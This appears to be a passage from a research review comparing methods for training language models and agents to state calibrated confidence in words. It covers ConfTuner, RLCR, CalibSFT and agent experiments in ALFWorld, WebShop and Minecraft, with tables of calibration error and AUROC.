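*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2022) fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. The target confidence for each problem was GPT-3's average accuracy on problems of that kind. The stated confidence stayed moderately well calibrated on kinds of problems not in the training data.

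Later methods need only to know whether each answer was right. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, look at the probability $q_i$ that the model gives to each number $i$ from 0 to 100 when it states its confidence. Training then lowers the average Brier penalty over all those numbers:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(Y-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

Suppose the model gives a wrong answer and is equally likely to state 90% or 50% confidence. The penalty is $0.5\times0.81+0.5\times0.25=0.53$, and it falls to 0.25 if the model always states 50%. Li and colleagues prove that, on average, the penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to its true chance of being right.

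RLCR's models reason about the question, answer it, analyse how sure they can be, and then state a number. Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model this way on HotpotQA, after removing some of the paragraphs that the model needed for its answers. They trained another copy on mathematics. Both studies then tested their models on other sets of questions:

| Method and model | Trained on | ECE, familiar questions: before | After | ECE, other questions: before | After |
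|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 (7B) | HotpotQA | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 (7B) | Mathematics | 0.39 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, Llama 3.1 (8B) | HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| ConfTuner, Qwen2.5 (7B) | HotpotQA | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| ConfTuner, Ministral (8B) | HotpotQA | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.21 |

Calibration improves on unfamiliar questions in every row, but usually much less than on familiar ones. These averages hide some failures. For example, ConfTuner left the Qwen model's ECE at 0.13 on school mathematics.

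Damani and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on HotpotQA with a reward for correct answers only. On the other questions, its ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46 and its AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50. It got 46% of those questions wrong, the same as its ECE, so it must have stated a confidence near 100% almost every time. Training on the same data with RLCR's reward improved calibration.

RLCR also asks the model to analyse its uncertainty, but this analysis explains only part of the difference in calibration. Adding it to the model trained only for correct answers lowered ECE on the other questions from 0.46 to 0.39. The RLCR model had an ECE of 0.26 even without the analysis.

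In another experiment, Damani and colleagues trained the model on 500 written examples of uncertainty analysis before RLCR training on mathematics. Its accuracy on other subjects was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% after RLCR alone and 47.8% before any training. They suspect that catastrophic forgetting caused the drop. Yet this model had the lowest ECE on those subjects, 0.18, so a model can apparently lose some general ability and still state its confidence more accurately.

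### Confidence that bunches at a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence levels that a model states, and most models state very few different ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, gave mathematics questions to three open models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 0.5, and the models often stated high confidence in wrong answers too. The researchers also trained one of these models, Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, using RLCR's reward. Its ECE fell during training, but its AUROC didn't rise. The model had mostly shifted between a few numbers that it used often.

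They show why these favourites persist. If the model states the number $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and that number earns an expected reward of $u_i$, training changes the model's preference for it in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u)$$

where $\bar u$ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might state. Suppose the true chance of being right is 0.3, and the model states 0.95 in 99% of cases and 0.3 in the other 1%. Stating 0.3 earns much more, but the model does it so rarely that the push towards it is about 25 times weaker than if both numbers were equally common.

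Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore broaden the range of numbers before reinforcement learning begins. Their method, CalibSFT, is a stage of supervised fine-tuning:

1. **Sample.** The model answers each training question 50 times.
2. **Set a target.** The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the success rate on that question and the result of that answer (1 or 0). If the model gets a question right 40% of the time, the target is 0.7 for a right answer and 0.2 for a wrong one.
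3. **Balance.** Training uses equal numbers of answers for each target value, because 61% of the targets would otherwise be exactly 0 or 1.
4. **Train.** The model learns the target confidence for every answer, but it learns the reasoning only from right answers.

The table gives the results for Qwen3 on general questions, after training on mathematics only.

| Training on mathematics | ECE, general questions | AUROC, general questions |
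|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Reinforcement learning for correct answers only | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| CalibSFT only | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.18 | 0.71 |

CalibSFT alone nearly halves the calibration error on unfamiliar questions, but the model's stated confidence becomes worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. The model has learned to state lower confidence without learning which unfamiliar questions it is more likely to get wrong. Adding reinforcement learning corrects this, although the final AUROC is only 0.05 above the untrained model's.

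Spreading out an agent's stated confidence doesn't by itself make it more informative. In one set of experiments, Hathidara gave a shopping agent a bonus for stating numbers near 0.5, to stop its confidence from collapsing to 0 or 1. Larger bonuses made the stated confidence worse at ranking successes above failures, and AUROC fell from 0.75 to 0.56.

Xuan and colleagues' search agents may have collapsed in this way. With the new reward, each of the two smaller models has an ECE almost identical to its Brier score on every test (0.272 and 0.272 on one, 0.106 and 0.106 on another). The two scores match when an agent states only 0 or 1, because both then equal the share of attempts on which its number was wrong. Such an agent can tell a supervisor which answers to distrust, but it can't express moderate doubt.

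### Rewarding the outcome of a whole episode

In all these studies, the agent states its confidence in a finished answer. Hathidara trained an agent to state, after each action, how likely the whole episode was to succeed. He used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model in ALFWorld (the household game), TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop, with separate training for each. The first version of the training used recordings:

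1. **Record.** The untrained model plays each game once.
2. **Label.** Every step in a recording gets the final result of its episode, 1 or 0.
3. **Train.** At each recorded step, the model writes an action and a confidence eight times. It earns 0.5 for repeating the recorded action, 0.2 for writing the confidence in the required form, and up to 0.3 from the Brier reward.

The training used LoRA. The table gives AUROCs on recordings held out from training. Its third column comes from a baseline that uses only how far into the episode a step is and how much text the agent wrote.

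| Environment | Stated confidence: before | After | Step depth and output length only | After, with depth and length removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training improved the ranking in all three environments. Among the 10% of steps where the trained agent was most confident, success was about 4.3 times as common as average. But the baseline beat the trained agent in ALFWorld and TextWorld. Successful episodes usually end early, while failed ones can run to the time limit, so a supervisor could tell from a step counter that a late step probably belongs to a failure.

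The last column shows that the trained model's confidence still ranks steps much better than chance after a statistical correction for depth and length, so it reflects more than the number of steps taken. With the same correction, the untrained model's confidence stays near chance, between 0.48 and 0.53.

Hathidara also varied the reward on WebShop. An agent rewarded only for the task reached an AUROC of 0.559, while agents trained with one of six confidence rewards reached between 0.820 and 0.882. The improper reward $1-|c-Y|$, one of the six, did about as well as the others (0.839). So a reward can teach an agent to rank its attempts without teaching it to state the right probability.

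In Hathidara's tests, the untrained model's token entropy predicted success better than its stated confidence did in all three environments. Low entropy (probability concentrated on a few tokens) predicted success with AUROCs of 0.741 in ALFWorld, 0.667 in TextWorld and 0.806 in WebShop. Training may therefore have taught the model to put into words information that its output already contained, much as Shi and colleagues restored honesty by repairing neurons. Hathidara didn't test this directly.

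The WebShop recordings contain only about 20 successful steps, so an AUROC of 0.850 could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.77 to 0.91. A more important limitation is that the trained agent predicted the results of episodes the untrained model had already finished, and never played any itself.

### When the agent states no readable confidence

Some of the improvement came from the model learning to write a confidence at all. In the WebShop test where only 8% of the untrained model's numbers were readable, each missing number counted as 0.5, so most comparisons between a success and a failure were ties.

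This limits the AUROC severely, whatever the model knows. Suppose a share $r$ of the confidences is readable, equally for successes and failures, and that every readable number is on the correct side of 0.5. Only pairs in which both numbers are missing are then ties, so

$$\text{AUROC}=1-\tfrac12(1-r)^2$$

With $r=0.08$, this is 0.58. A model that could predict its failures perfectly would still look as if it were almost guessing.

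Excluding steps where the untrained model gave no readable confidence number raises its AUROC from 0.517 to 0.610 in ALFWorld and from 0.578 to 0.619 in TextWorld. In WebShop, the readable steps include only two successes, too few for a meaningful AUROC. The table therefore somewhat understates how well the untrained model's confidence predicted success, and part of the gain from training comes from learning to give the number in the required format.

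Training for the task alone only raised the share of readable confidence numbers on WebShop from 8% to 56%, while all six confidence rewards raised it to 100%. Training with PPO, a different algorithm that learns a separate estimate of future reward, made the agent stop writing readable numbers, and its AUROC was 0.500 in every run.

### Training while the agent plays

In a second set of experiments, Hathidara trained the agent while it played ALFWorld. In each of 120 rounds, the agent made six attempts at each of four tasks. The training compared attempts at the same task and favoured those that succeeded and those with more accurate confidence. He tried four versions of the confidence reward, each adding a term to the Brier reward to discourage bunched confidence values. A control agent earned its extra reward only for formatting the confidence tag correctly.

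The untrained agent wrote the tag correctly 97.8% of the time in this test, so missing numbers have little effect on the results. The table shows results on 128 new ALFWorld tasks.

| Agent | Episodes completed | ECE, all steps | AUROC, first three steps | Success in the most confident 10% of early steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 20.1% | 0.419 | 0.689 | 49% |
| Control, rewarded for the tag | 18.8% | 0.429 | 0.708 | 47% |
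| Four confidence rewards | 18.9% to 20.3% | 0.053 to 0.115 | 0.737 to 0.790 | 56% to 66% |

The confidence rewards made the agent's stated confidence more accurate without making it noticeably worse at the tasks. The control agent had about the same success rate and practised using the same confidence tag, but its stated confidence became hardly any more accurate, so the improvement must come from rewarding accuracy.

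Hathidara points out that much of the fall in ECE comes from the agent learning how rare success is. Failed episodes are longer, so only about 5% of all steps come from successful ones. Training lowered the agent's average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. An agent that always stated the average success rate would have a Brier score of 0.044 to 0.054 over all steps, and the trained agents scored in the same range. In the first three steps, the trained agents did slightly better, scoring 0.137 to 0.157, compared with about 0.151 to 0.162 for an agent that always stated the average.

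The AUROC gains are more convincing evidence that the stated confidence became more informative, but they are modest, and each version was trained only once. A model twice the size was no better calibrated before training, with an ECE of 0.425. Training raised its AUROC from 0.697 to 0.729, a difference that could be due to chance.

The live test also complicates the claim that the untrained agent's confidence is no better than guessing. In the same game, its confidence ranked its attempts much better when it played live (AUROC 0.740 over all steps) than on the recordings (0.517). Missing numbers explain only part of the difference. The agent was overconfident in both tests.

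### Which tasks will fail, but rarely which attempts

A high AUROC can come from recognising hard tasks, which helps a supervisor choose what to give the agent, or from noticing that an attempt is going wrong. Hathidara separates these two skills. For the first, he replaces each confidence with the agent's average for that task, which leaves only differences between tasks. For the second, he compares successful and failed attempts at the same task, which removes differences in difficulty. These are the AUROCs for the first three steps in ALFWorld:

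| Comparison | Untrained | Control | Four confidence rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.858 | 0.848 to 0.897 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.606 | 0.571 | 0.585 to 0.661 |

The untrained agent was already good at recognising which tasks it would fail. Training seems to have made all four versions slightly better at this, though only one of the gains is clearly larger than chance would produce. None of the versions clearly improved at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task, which was the main measure chosen in advance. Only 15 to 20 tasks had both a success and a failure, so the test could have missed a small improvement.

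Training most clearly improved how early the agent recognises a task it will fail. When it always chose its most probable output, the untrained agent stated 0.50 on the first step of all 64 tasks in one test, and began to distinguish between tasks only after seeing how the game responded. Training raised the AUROC on the first step from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. Every attempt at a task looks the same on the first step, and the trained agent still couldn't tell which attempts would succeed.

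### Environments outside the training

Learning that heating an egg usually fails in ALFWorld doesn't help an agent estimate its chance of success in a shopping task. Testing whether confidence training generalises therefore requires running a trained agent in an environment it has never trained in. Hathidara describes an experiment in TextWorld as transfer to a second environment, but he trained the agent again in TextWorld. The experiment shows that the method works in more than one game, but not that the learned confidence carries over.

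The TextWorld agent seemed to get better at telling which of its attempts would succeed. On tasks that both the trained and untrained agents sometimes completed, its AUROC for attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 on the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps. But over all tasks with both successes and failures, the three-step AUROC was 0.476 for the untrained agent, 0.506 for the trained one and 0.517 for the control. All three are close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the paper does not attribute the gain to the confidence reward. A live WebShop experiment was inconclusive because the agent succeeded in only about 1% of episodes.

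Xuan and colleagues came closer to testing transfer. They trained their search agents with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, then gave them new questions and a live web search, with no further training. They report that these agents were better calibrated than the ordinary search agents, with almost the same accuracy. The source of information had changed, but the task was still to search for an answer. They also present results on mathematics as generalisation, but those results come from a new agent trained on mathematics.

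None of these studies trained an agent's confidence in one environment, such as ALFWorld, and tested it in another, such as WebShop. The evidence for transfer comes from tests with new questions and a new search engine. The agents worked entirely in text.

### Training to act can raise or lower confidence

Xuan and colleagues also measured how stated confidence changes when training rewards only success at the task. They compared three versions of the same 3-billion-parameter model: one without tools, one with a tool but no training to use it, and one trained to use the tool through reinforcement learning. The tool was web search for some agents and running code for others. The table shows average confidence on questions that all three versions got wrong, so lower is better.

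| Questions | Tool | No tool | Tool, no training | Tool, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Search | 0.879 | 0.901 | 0.948 |
| HotpotQA | Search | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.967 |
| AIME 2024 | Code | 0.968 | 0.915 | 0.868 |
| AIME 2025 | Code | 0.968 | 0.904 | 0.879 |
| MATH-500 | Code | 0.971 | 0.913 | 0.890 |

Learning to search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, while learning to run code made it less confident in them. Differences in success rate can't explain this, because every version failed on the same questions. Xuan and colleagues think the tools' feedback is responsible. Code that fails returns an error message, but a search nearly always returns something, and the model treats that as a sign that its answer is right.

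A physical or simulated world gives both kinds of feedback. In Minecraft, a player can't craft a pickaxe without the materials, but an agent searching for a cow can walk in the wrong direction for a long time without seeing any sign of its mistake. If the explanation is right, training in such a world could raise or lower an agent's confidence. However, the table covers only confidence in wrong answers, so a model that became less confident in everything would also look better.

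### Consequences for the Minecraft result

A small general model can state inaccurate confidence even before it is trained for a task. Hathidara's untrained agent had an ECE of 0.42 in ALFWorld, and Damani and colleagues' untrained Qwen model had an AUROC of 0.54 on most of its tests, about the same as MineLLM's 0.53 in Minecraft. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison, but these results show that fine-tuning need not be the cause of a score like MineLLM's. If MineLLM often failed to write a readable number, that alone could explain its score, depending on how Yu, Shah and colleagues scored missing answers.

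Further fine-tuning can also make an agent's stated confidence more accurate, if the training rewards that accuracy. Damani and colleagues' comparison is the clearest case, because they trained the same model on the same questions and its stated confidence became more or less accurate depending on the reward. MineLLM and STEVE were not rewarded for accurate confidence, so what Yu, Shah and colleagues observed in them may be due more to their training objectives than to fine-tuning in general.

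Training STEVE this way in Minecraft would show whether it can still state a useful confidence in words. Hathidara's results suggest choosing tasks that STEVE sometimes completes, because an agent that almost always fails, as his did in live WebShop, can lower its ECE by stating a confidence near zero every time.
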